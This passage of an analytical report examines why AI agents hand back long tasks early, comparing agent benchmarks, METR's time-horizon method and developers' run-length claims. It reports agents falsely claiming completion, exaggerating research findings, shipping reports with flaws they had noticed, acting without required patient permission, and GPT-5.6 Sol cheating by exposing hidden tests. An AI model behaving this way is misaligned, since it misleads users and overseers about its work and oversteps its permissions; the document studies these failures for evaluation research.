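Some of the long tasks are clearly hard, since no model fully completed any of the largest research or manufacturing tasks. The document business provides some of the better evidence that an agent stops because the job is long rather than because it is too hard, since a longer task there mostly means repeating the same procedure. Gemini completed 98.9% of the pages at the smallest size, 86.7% at the second largest and 32.8% at the largest, while Grok completed every page at every size. Longer tasks do have longer chains of pages that depend on one another,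 so the work isn't entirely uniform, but a model that can publish most of 50 pages probably has the skill to publish more than a third of 100.

The strict definition of a low-progress stop misses milder cases. Across all sizes, 656 runs met at least three-quarters of their goals but left the rest unfinished. None of them is included in the table, although a user who needed all 80 pages would probably not be satisfied with 65.

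### One model, two harnesses

Liu and colleagues also reran 50 of the finance tasks, ten of each size, with GPT-5.6 Sol inside Codex. They kept the reasoning setting and the call allowances the same.

| Set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol | Succeeded | Submitted a failed final answer | Ran out of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harness | 9 (18%) | 38 | 3 |
| Codex | 42 (84%) | 8 | 0 |

A gap of 66 points on identical tasks is very large, and it is a reason for caution about blaming a model for a stop. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness, because the two set-ups differed in several ways. In the main set-up, the model had to write every request as a JSON object, a strict text format, and work through a layer of packaged skills. In Codex, it called the business operations directly. The two set-ups also accessed the model through different providers, and Codex compacted long sessions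 in its own way. Any of these differences could explain most of the gap. Codex also has the advantage that OpenAI builds it for its own models.

The failures that Codex removed were faults, but much less severe than stopping at page 11 of 81. In the main evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol met 94% of the individual goals on the smallest finance tasks and 86% on the largest, while its success on whole tasks fell from 67% to zero. Most of its failed finance answers therefore came after it had done most of the work, with some closing, review or publication step wrong or missing. The rerun included no document tasks, so it doesn't show whether Codex would have got the agent past page 11.

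*NL2Repo-Bench*, by contrast, concludes that the model matters much more than the harness. Sonnet 4.5's mean score was 39.9% in OpenHands, 40.2% in Claude Code and 39.2% in Cursor's command-line agent. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 800 runs on research tasks, where the same kinds of failure occurred in all eight pairings of model and harness.

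Both results are weaker than they look, because no model ran in more than one harness. Fei and colleagues ran six models in Claude Code, GPT-5 mini in Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's Gemini CLI, so the design can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the harness. It does show that models differ within the same harness. Among the six in Claude Code, the number of failures found by the researchers' automated judge ranged from 1,396 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 1,818 for Qwen3.7-Max.

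*NL2Repo-Bench* makes a proper comparison by running one model in three harnesses, but it measures scores, not stops. The model also comes from a family that hardly ever stopped before step 100, so there was little early stopping for a harness to prevent. GPT-5 would have been a more informative choice, because a harness that replied "yes, go ahead" to each question might have completed many of the 84.5% of its runs that were left incomplete, but *NL2Repo-Bench* ran GPT-5 only in OpenHands. According to a footnote, Gemini 3 Pro kept getting stuck in loops in OpenHands and was run in Cursor instead, so the choice of harness evidently mattered a lot for that model.

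Scoring also explains part of the disagreement. The average share of tests passed changes gradually, but *SkillHorizon* counts a finance task as a success only if everything is right. A harness that helps with the last few steps can therefore turn near misses into passes.

The harness probably matters most when it suits the model badly or when the model tends to wait for a person. This complicates the developers' claim. Sonnet 4.5 beat Sonnet 4 by 2.9 points, while a change of set-up shifted GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 66. If a company updates its harness when it releases a model, users experience both changes as a single upgrade, and a drop in early handbacks could come almost entirely from the harness.

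### Stopping because the next step is out of sight

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) offers the best evidence on why agents stop. It contains 47 simulated cases built from the files of real patient advocates, who help patients get care that a clinician has recommended. In a typical case, a patient's walker has broken, and the agent must find out which insurer pays, get a prescription and the patient's consent, and order a replacement. The agent sends messages to simulated clinics, suppliers and insurers, each of which has some of the information. A program checks in advance that every case can be completed in at least one permitted way.

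Fourteen models each worked through every case three times in one shared harness, with a limit of 150 actions. Of the 1,974 runs, 1,053 didn't reach all the required outcomes. In 744 of those (71% of incomplete runs, or 38% of all runs), the agent called the "finish" tool while required work was still open. Only 219 hit the action limit. In all but 3% of the early finishes, the agent had carried out at least one operation before it stopped.

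The instructions don't seem to be at fault. In one case, the brief included the instruction "Do not stop at finding equipment or starting a request" and listed the follow-up work. The 14 models made 42 attempts at that case, and none reached all the required outcomes.

Vasudevan and colleagues then gave two of the models a verified list of operations that would complete the case. Gemini 3.7 Flash had left 87 of its 141 runs incomplete, all before reaching the action limit, but left 4 incomplete with the list. Muse Spark 1.2, a model from Meta, went from 67 incomplete runs to 3. The researchers conclude that the models had trouble finding the steps, since both could follow them when given the list.

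That seems right but incomplete, because a route tells the agent both what to do next and that there is something left to do. The experiment would therefore fix both an agent that stops because it can't find the next clinic to call and one that stops because it thinks it has finished, which are different faults. Telling the agent to try harder may achieve little in either case. The delays, unanswered calls and misleading contacts that the researchers had added for realism weren't what made the agents give up. When the researchers removed them, completion rose by 2 points for Muse Spark and fell by 8 points for Gemini.

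A larger action limit would help only some models. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs, and Muse Spark did so in 33%. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 46 actions and never reached the limit.

Many of the agents also reported success. Reviewers who didn't know the model or the result read the closing summaries and judged that 717 clearly claimed the case was complete. In 233 of those (32%), it wasn't. This is lower than the 57% that Zeng and colleagues found for clean reports on programming requests, though the two sets of tasks have little in common. The researchers left out the 34% of summaries that mixed finished and unfinished work. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and others settled the disputes, so the 32% is somewhat uncertain.

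Even so, the gap between models is large. When Claude Opus 5 claimed completion, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku is both nine months older and two sizes smaller than Opus, so this comparison can't separate the effect of progress from that of size.

The agent broke a rule in 254 of the 921 runs that reached every outcome, most often by acting without a permission it needed. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, 81.6%, but broke a rule in 36% of those. Some of the apparent persistence in completion rates therefore comes from agents continuing when they should have asked the patient.

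### Delivering a report with a known flaw

Fei and colleagues used 100 research tasks. Seventy are open-ended, with no single right answer to test against, and the other 30 have a measurable target, such as the best published result. They drew the tasks from published papers, gave the agent the state of the field and an unresolved problem, and withheld the findings. The agent then had to plan a study, search the literature, run the analysis, write a report and review its own work. Runs averaged about 92 steps. Another agent then read each run's code, logs and report and labelled what had gone wrong, using a list of 45 failure patterns that human experts had drawn up.

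One of the patterns is premature termination, defined as giving up at the first sign of trouble in execution. It isn't among the most common. Together with two related patterns, over-tuning small details and sticking with a dead end, it makes up 11% of the labels in its group, or roughly 390 labels over the 800 runs. Premature termination alone therefore affected fewer than half of the runs, and probably far fewer.

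The most common pattern would not show up in a count of "giving up". In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a serious flaw while reviewing its own work, then delivered the report without fixing it. In one run, the agent compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting the energy use of heating and cooling systems. Its main finding was that the simple model had 22.4% less error, but the neural network had barely trained and did little better than guessing the average. The agent called the finding "uninterpretable" in its own review but left it at the top of the abstract. Retraining the network, or adding the basic comparison that it had asked for in its review, would have taken a one-line change.

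This fits the definition of an early handback unusually well because useful work remained, the agent could do it without help, and the agent had written down what it was. Overstated success was nearly as common. In 78.1% of runs, the report exaggerated the findings and left out negative results.

Fei and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. Every run had a fixed limit on time and tokens, and they don't report how much was left at the end, so some agents may have noticed a flaw but had no time to repair it. That is hard to believe when the repair was a one-line change, but it could explain other cases. Their automated judge agreed well with the experts overall (a kappa of 0.75 on a sample of 50 runs), but they consider the group of patterns that includes premature termination and unfixed flaws less reliable than the rest of the list.

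An agent can also give up on the part of a task that matters but keep running, so that it looks persistent by step count. In one of the 30 tasks with a measurable target, the score was the average over six problems, and the agent was ahead of the published result on four. Its score of −12.1 on one of the other two dragged down the average. The agent noted this, tried once to improve it and failed. It then used the rest of its budget on a problem where it already beat the published result, which raised the average from −2.03 to −1.96.

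### Comparing one generation with the next

None of the four benchmarks gives early-stop rates for two successive releases of the same size in the same harness.

| Benchmark | Closest it comes to successive releases | What it reports for them |
|---|---|---|
| *NL2Repo-Bench* | Sonnet 4 and 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 | Steps and scores for all four, exact stopping rates for Sonnet 4 |
| *SkillHorizon* | Five models from five developers | No pair to compare |
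| *BABA-Bench* | Three sizes of GPT-5.6, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 | Completion and limit hits, across different sizes |
| AutoResearch diagnostic | Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | Failure labels, across different sizes |

Comparing figures from different benchmarks doesn't fill the gap. GPT-5 failed to finish 84.5% of its libraries in 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol made low-progress stops on 42% of the largest *SkillHorizon* tasks in 2026. But the two benchmarks used different tasks, harnesses and definitions of a stop, so the drop doesn't show whether newer models quit less often. It shows only that a newer model from the same company still stops early, and often does so on long tasks.

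Model size also complicates comparisons, even within one generation. The three sizes of GPT-5.6 in *BABA-Bench* completed 44.0%, 53.9% and 60.3% of their runs, from smallest to largest. The 16-point gap between the smallest and largest is bigger than the gain from many releases, so comparing an older small model with a newer large one would show progress even if only size had changed.

The missing comparison wouldn't cost much. Vasudevan and colleagues put the cost of running Claude Opus 5 three times on all their cases at about $770 for 141 runs. At that price, the roughly 430 runs needed to tell a 90% finishing rate from a 95% one would cost about $2,350 per model. More runs may be needed because repeated runs of the same case aren't independent. Their harness and grader already exist. Access to old models may be harder to get than funding, since Opus 4.5 is already past the earliest date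 on which Anthropic may retire it.

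## METR's time-horizon measurements

METR comes closer to the comparison those benchmarks lack. Since early 2025 it has run successive Opus and GPT releases on a shared set of tasks and published a time horizon as the main figure for each. The time horizon rose from about five minutes for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to around half a day for the leading models of 2026. But it measures success, and METR's scoring treats an early handback the same way as bad code. A longer horizon may therefore mean fewer early handbacks, better work or both.

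### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to complete each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of any one slow attempt. If METR has no usable human time for a task, a researcher estimates the length. Most tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

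An agent then attempts every task several times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it gets six runs per task, each with a limit on tokens and time. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success *p* from the human time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*β*)

*H* is the 50% time horizon, because when *t* equals *H*, the fraction in the brackets is 1 and *p* is one half. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by the same factor. METR picks the *H* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. It computes the confidence interval by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts many times and refitting the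 curve each time.

The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon is *H* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). For Claude Opus 4.6, *H* is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, which makes *β* roughly 0.6. This curve is shallow, and it predicts success on about 82% of attempts at one-hour tasks and still about 40% at 24-hour tasks.

METR measures time horizons by how long tasks take people, not by how long agents run. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a five-hour task in an hour. Some developers now report agents working for 24 hours, but an agent can run that long and still fail. Anthropic's usage study also distinguishes an agent's horizon from the length of its turns.

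### The series from 2024 to 2026

The table gives the 50% horizon with its 95% interval. Time Horizon 1.0 is METR's original set of 170 tasks, and Time Horizon 1.1 is the 228-task set that replaced it in January 2026.

| Model | Released | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 min (4–18 min) | 5 min (3–10 min) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.9 h (0.5–1.6) | 1.0 h (0.5–1.8) |
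| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 h (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 h (1.2–3.4) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.4 h (0.7–2.4) | 1.7 h (1.0–2.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1.9 h (0.9–3.6) | Not re-estimated in January |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 h (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.9 h (1.4–6.9) | Not re-estimated in January |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 h (1.8–21) | 5.3 h (2.8–12) |
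| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | None | 12 h (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | None | At the suite's 16-hour ceiling |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | None | 11.3 h (5–40), if cheating counts as failure |

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours. In March 2026 it found that a penalty term in its fitting procedure had made the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. The table's Time Horizon 1.1 figures for 2025 models predate that correction, so the figures for the newer of those models are probably a little high.

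The order of the models is not in much doubt, even though neighboring intervals overlap a great deal. Most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite, and all the models face much the same tasks, so a harder set would lower all their estimates together.

In January, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the open-source Inspect. Time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time of the best horizon, measured over models released since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. The two doubling times are based on mostly the same models, but not entirely, because METR re-estimated only some of them. METR attributes the shorter doubling time to lower estimates for older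 models and higher ones for recent models, caused mainly by the new tasks and random noise. The measured rate of improvement therefore depends partly on which tasks METR uses.

### Stopping early and being wrong

The success rate that feeds the curve is a product of two things:

success rate = (share of runs without an early stop) × (success rate in those runs)

An agent that stops early in 20% of its runs and succeeds in 60% of the rest scores 48%. If its successor never stops early and is no more skilled, it scores 60%. But two other successors would get the same 60%:

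| Agent | Stops early | Succeeds in the other runs | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 60% | 48% |
| Successor that never stops early | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Successor with more skill, equally quick to stop | 20% | 75% | 60% |
| Successor with more skill, quicker to stop | 30% | 86% | 60% |

Because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in success rate produces a large change in time horizon. Consider an agent identical to Opus 4.6 except that it stops early, and so fails, in 20% of its runs at every task length. Its 50% time horizon would be the task length at which Opus 4.6 succeeds 62.5% of the time, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That is about 5 hours, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Eliminating a 20% early-stop rate could therefore more than double an agent's time horizon with no gain in skill.

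That calculation probably overstates the effect, since it assumes that the abandoned runs would have gone as well as the others. Agents may well quit more often on tasks they would have failed anyway, in which case persisting wouldn't help much.

If a new model stopped abandoning trivial tasks and changed in no other way, its measured horizon could shrink because of how METR fits its curve. In its March 2026 analysis, METR took Opus 4.6's results and counted every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic model predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve and move its 50% point to longer tasks.

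### Looking for early stops in METR's runs

METR's methods page and its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max don't give the share of runs that agents submitted early, but they describe conditions that make some kinds of early handback unlikely. No user is waiting in a METR run, so an agent gains nothing by asking whether to proceed. Before the main test, staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness (which METR calls a "scaffold") and adjust it to remove spurious failures. These probably include stopping to ask for permission. To the extent that the adjustments remove such habits, METR's time-horizon series understates how much they differ between models.

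METR gives agents large token budgets. It allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest allowance up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. For some models, the score rose again near the end of the budget, after the harness reminded the agent that it was nearly out of tokens and should submit. Those agents had passing work they hadn't submitted, which is the opposite of an early handback. METR counts a run that never finishes as a failure.

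One of METR's examples gives a rough upper limit on how often GPT-5 quit early. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 passed all six attempts at about a third of the tasks, failed all six at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had the same chance *s* of quitting early in any run, whatever the task, it would very rarely quit six times out of six, so it must have failed the always-failed third for other reasons. That leaves at most two-thirds of the tasks that it could reliably do, and it passed every attempt at half of those. The chance of not quitting in any of six attempts, (1 − *s*)^6, must therefore be at least one half, so *s* can't be much above 11%.

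An 11% early-stop rate is far below the figure in *NL2Repo-Bench*, where GPT-5 failed to declare 84.5% of its libraries finished, mostly because it was waiting for a user. The tasks differ as well as the harness, but the contrast suggests that much of GPT-5's stopping depended on the setting. Eliminating an 11% early-stop rate would lengthen GPT-5's horizon by about a third. Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded horizons of 3 hours for GPT-5 and 6 hours for GPT-5.2, so random early stopping can't account for most of the gain.

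The calculation has a serious gap because it would miss stops that depend on the task. If GPT-5 always submitted its work on a certain task as soon as its own inadequate tests passed, it would fail all six attempts, and the result would look like a lack of skill. Zeng and colleagues found that agents typically stop at such moments.

METR also tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, on a slightly different set of tasks. The estimated horizon dropped below one hour, from 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual harness. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for somewhat different workflows. Codex ends the turn after any reply without a tool call, which would hurt an agent working alone, though METR doesn't identify this as the cause. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better in Codex.

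METR already has transcripts that could largely settle whether newer agents quit less often. It used an automated monitor to screen 385 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs for signs of cheating, and staff checked the 27 it flagged. Screening each release's runs for early submission in the same way would give a rate for each release.

METR averages only the successful human times, so people who give up don't affect that average either. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%, because the tasks then count as longer.

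### The GPT-5.6 Sol scoring dispute

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In some runs, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls.

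Each way of scoring these runs gives a different horizon:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, because excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The 270-hour figure is about nine times the length of the longest task in the suite. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that Sol is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos by the standard rule.

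Counting every cheating run as a failure, or every one as a success, is an unfair measure of ability, because an agent that stole the answer might or might not have found it honestly. For handback, the strict rule, which counts them all as failures, seems right. An agent that copies a hidden answer and submits it has left the permitted work undone and presented it as done, which is a kind of false completion report. Of the three scores, the strict one therefore comes closest to showing how often Sol did the job, though it doesn't separate cheating from honest mistakes and early stops.

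The scoring rule for cheating runs has come to matter more over time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR confirmed 14 cheating runs, and marking them as failures cut the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, a factor of 1.4. For GPT-5.4, an AI-generated news item by Smith, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 with the gamed runs counted, a factor of 2.3. For Sol the factor is about 24. The increase is partly due to more cheating and partly due to a lack of hard tasks, since a few extra passes on the longest tasks shift the curve a lot when there are few harder ones. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat.

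### A suite that ran out of hard tasks

To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it passes. Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest tasks, so the data put only a weak upper limit on its horizon. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

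None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR has human completion times for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. This is a problem for studying handback, because long tasks give an agent the most chances to stop.

METR's definition of a task also excludes much long, repetitive work. A task has to be a coherent unit that people couldn't trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour math problems count as one-hour tasks done a thousand times. That is sensible for measuring difficulty, but *SkillHorizon*'s clearest early stops, such as GPT-5.6 Sol quitting after 11 of 81 pages, came in a job of roughly the excluded kind. A model with a 12-hour horizon could still be prone to stopping early on such work.

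### How far the hours depend on the analysis

METR's March 2026 analysis reran the Opus 4.6 estimate under a range of reasonable alternatives.

| Version of the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | About 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
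| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these figures fall within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours but below the headline estimate. The noise adjustment accounts for unreliable human times. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and the lengths of the tasks that look longest are probably overestimated. METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain.

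When METR left out the public tasks, most models' time horizons changed by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Nearly all of its advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning problems in which the agent keeps improving a result. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. On private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon is roughly a third to two-thirds longer than Opus 4.5's, rather than more than twice as long. Persistence should help on optimization problems with no obvious end point, so some of the gain might come from Opus 4.6 working for longer. METR suspects that the result mainly reflects noise from the small number of tasks.

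The trend has held up better than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler found that each change to the treatment of human completion times moved the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The increase from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls largely within the easier range.

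### Passing the tests and being finished

A pass in METR's suite doesn't guarantee that the agent finished the job. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model worked alone, was told to implement each issue fully, and couldn't see the maintainers' tests. Its code passed those tests 38% of the time. Reviewers then read 15 of the submissions and found none that a project could accept as it was.

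Four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission usable, about a third of the original time. These look like early handbacks by the definition used here, because the agent could have written the missing tests and documentation without help, yet they would count as successes in a time-horizon measurement. Four cases are very few, and METR used a basic harness with a model from early 2025. The projects' standards are also stricter than most, so the agent may have left some things out because it didn't know what the maintainers expect.

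Naam makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). Using figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work, he argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that agents can complete. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. He mostly disputes the extrapolations, so his objection doesn't invalidate METR's measurements on its own tasks, but it does make those measurements a poor guide to how often a user will get finished work back.

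METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that models are weaker where the work calls for judgment. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Work like this has no test suite to pass, so the agent has to judge for itself whether the result is good enough to hand over.

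## Run lengths claimed at model releases

When developers announce a new model, they often report how long an agent kept working, which is a different figure from METR's time horizon. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reported seven hours for Claude Opus 4. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reported more than seven hours for GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 tuned for coding. Two weeks later, Anthropic reported more than 30 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reported more than 24 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In June 2026, Amazon, which sells Claude models through its cloud service, described Claude Fable 5 as able to work "for days at a time".

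The latest figures are for teams of agents or for speed. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes teams of about 1,000 agents that spent eight days on one project and 30 hours on another. OpenAI now tends to advertise speed. It reports that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes for a computer-use task that took GPT-5.6 Sol about 75, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens by claiming better results with fewer output tokens.

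| Release | Claim | Who made it | Task named? | Restarts and human messages | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 7 hours | Anthropic, citing its customer Rakuten | Yes, a feature for an open-source library | One run, with "occasional guidance" | Rakuten compared the output with a reference method |
| GPT-5-Codex, September 2025 | Over 7 hours | OpenAI | No | Not given | None given |
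| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Over 30 hours | Anthropic | No | Not given | None given |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Over 24 hours | OpenAI | No | Not given | None given |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | "Days at a time" | Amazon | Not in Amazon's summary | Not in Amazon's summary | Not in Amazon's summary |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | About 40 minutes per task | OpenAI | Yes, a benchmark | Does not apply | The benchmark's own scoring |
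| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 8 days, for a project | An Anthropic engineer | Yes, a prototype operating system | Not in Mediasat's account | It starts up on a laptop |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 30 hours, for a project | Anthropic | Yes, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Not in Mediasat's account | The proof checker Lean |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | No run length among the headline claims | OpenAI | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

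The first five rows are about how long one agent can work. Only the first includes a named task, and none includes the number of runs behind it or an earlier model's result on the same task.

### Seven hours with occasional guidance

The Opus 4 claim is the best documented. Anthropic's *Rakuten accelerates development with Claude Code* reports that Kenta Naruse, an engineer at the Japanese company Rakuten, asked the agent to add a feature to vLLM, an open-source library with 12.5 million lines of code. The feature reads out the internal numbers that a language model computes. The agent finished in a single seven-hour run, and its output matched a reference method with 99.9% numerical accuracy.

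Naruse wrote no code during the seven hours but did provide "occasional guidance". In the launch announcement, Anthropic describes the same job as "running independently". How long the agent worked without help depends on how many messages Naruse sent and when. If there were six, evenly spaced, the longest stretch was one hour. Naruse may also have been answering questions the agent had stopped to ask, in which case the seven hours include handbacks.

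The apparent improvement also depends on which tasks are compared. An Anthropic employee told CCStartup (2025) that Opus 4 had worked coherently for up to 24 hours on tasks like playing Pokémon. When Sonnet 4.5 came out four months after Opus 4, Fortune (2025) compared its 30 hours with Opus 4's seven, a more than fourfold increase, but 30 hours is only a quarter longer than the Pokémon run. Anthropic didn't describe the 30-hour task, so nobody outside the company can tell which comparison is fairer.

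The claim also became stronger as others repeated it. Anthropic wrote that it had observed Sonnet 4.5 "maintaining focus" for more than 30 hours. Axios presented this as an ability in its headline, *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025). Fortune added that the agent had built an entire software application with minimal oversight. Edwards (2025), in *Anthropic says its new AI model "maintained focus" for 30 hours*, pointed out that the company had given no specific details of the tasks.

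### How compaction makes runs longer

Without compaction, a run ends when the agent's history fills the context window, even if the agent would otherwise continue. Codex compacts a session as it nears that limit, keeping the most important parts of the history, and repeats this until the task is complete. OpenAI describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the first model it trained to work across several context windows this way.

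This can make runs much longer even if the model is just as likely to stop as before. Suppose a task needs 1,000 steps, the context window holds 200, and the agent has a 0.1% chance of stopping too soon at each step.

| Outcome | Without compaction | With compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hands back early | 18% of runs | 63% of runs |
| Run hits the context limit | 82% | 0% |
| Agent finishes the task | 0% | 37% |
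| Average length | 181 steps | 632 steps |

With compaction, the average run is about three and a half times as long, and the agent completes a task it could never have completed before. The early handback rate per run rises by about the same factor, because runs that used to end at the limit now last long enough for the agent to stop by itself. A user would probably prefer the second column, but neither the longer runs nor the extra handbacks come from a change in the model.

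Compaction helps most when the agent rarely stops. If the chance of stopping were 1% per step, compaction would lengthen the average run only from 87 steps to 100. Compaction may also affect that chance. A summary that leaves out an unfinished item could lead the agent to report that everything is done. Training a model to work across context windows could instead make it less likely to stop when a window fills up.

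Anthropic's releases have also included memory aids. Opus 4 was better than earlier models at keeping notes when developers gave it access to files, and it wrote itself a navigation guide while playing Pokémon. Sonnet 4.5 came with a memory tool and a feature for editing the context, which Anthropic said would let agents "run even longer". *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* says the model runs longer and needs less intervention, and credits effort control (a setting for how much the model thinks), compaction and better tool use. All three are features of the platform around the model, so fewer interruptions wouldn't by themselves show that the model is less prone to quit.

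### The 24 hours of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

OpenAI says it has seen GPT-5.1-Codex-Max work on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. The company also says the model will keep improving its code, fix failing tests and "ultimately deliver a successful result".

OpenAI doesn't name the tasks or give the number of runs, so a reader can't tell whether the model ran this long once or routinely. It also doesn't say whether anyone restarted the agent or sent it messages, how much of the time the agent spent waiting for other programs, or who judged the results. It gives no figure for GPT-5-Codex on the same tasks, which would be needed to show that the newer model persists for longer.

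The second sentence is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own scores. The model solved 58.1% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents working at a command line, so it failed to deliver a successful result on about four in ten. Its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex, scored 52.8%, but OpenAI ran the new model at a higher effort setting, which may account for some of the gain.

OpenAI also included a video of the agent restructuring Codex's own source code. It shows the harness compacting the session automatically, but OpenAI trimmed and sped up the recording, so it isn't evidence of how long the agent worked without help.

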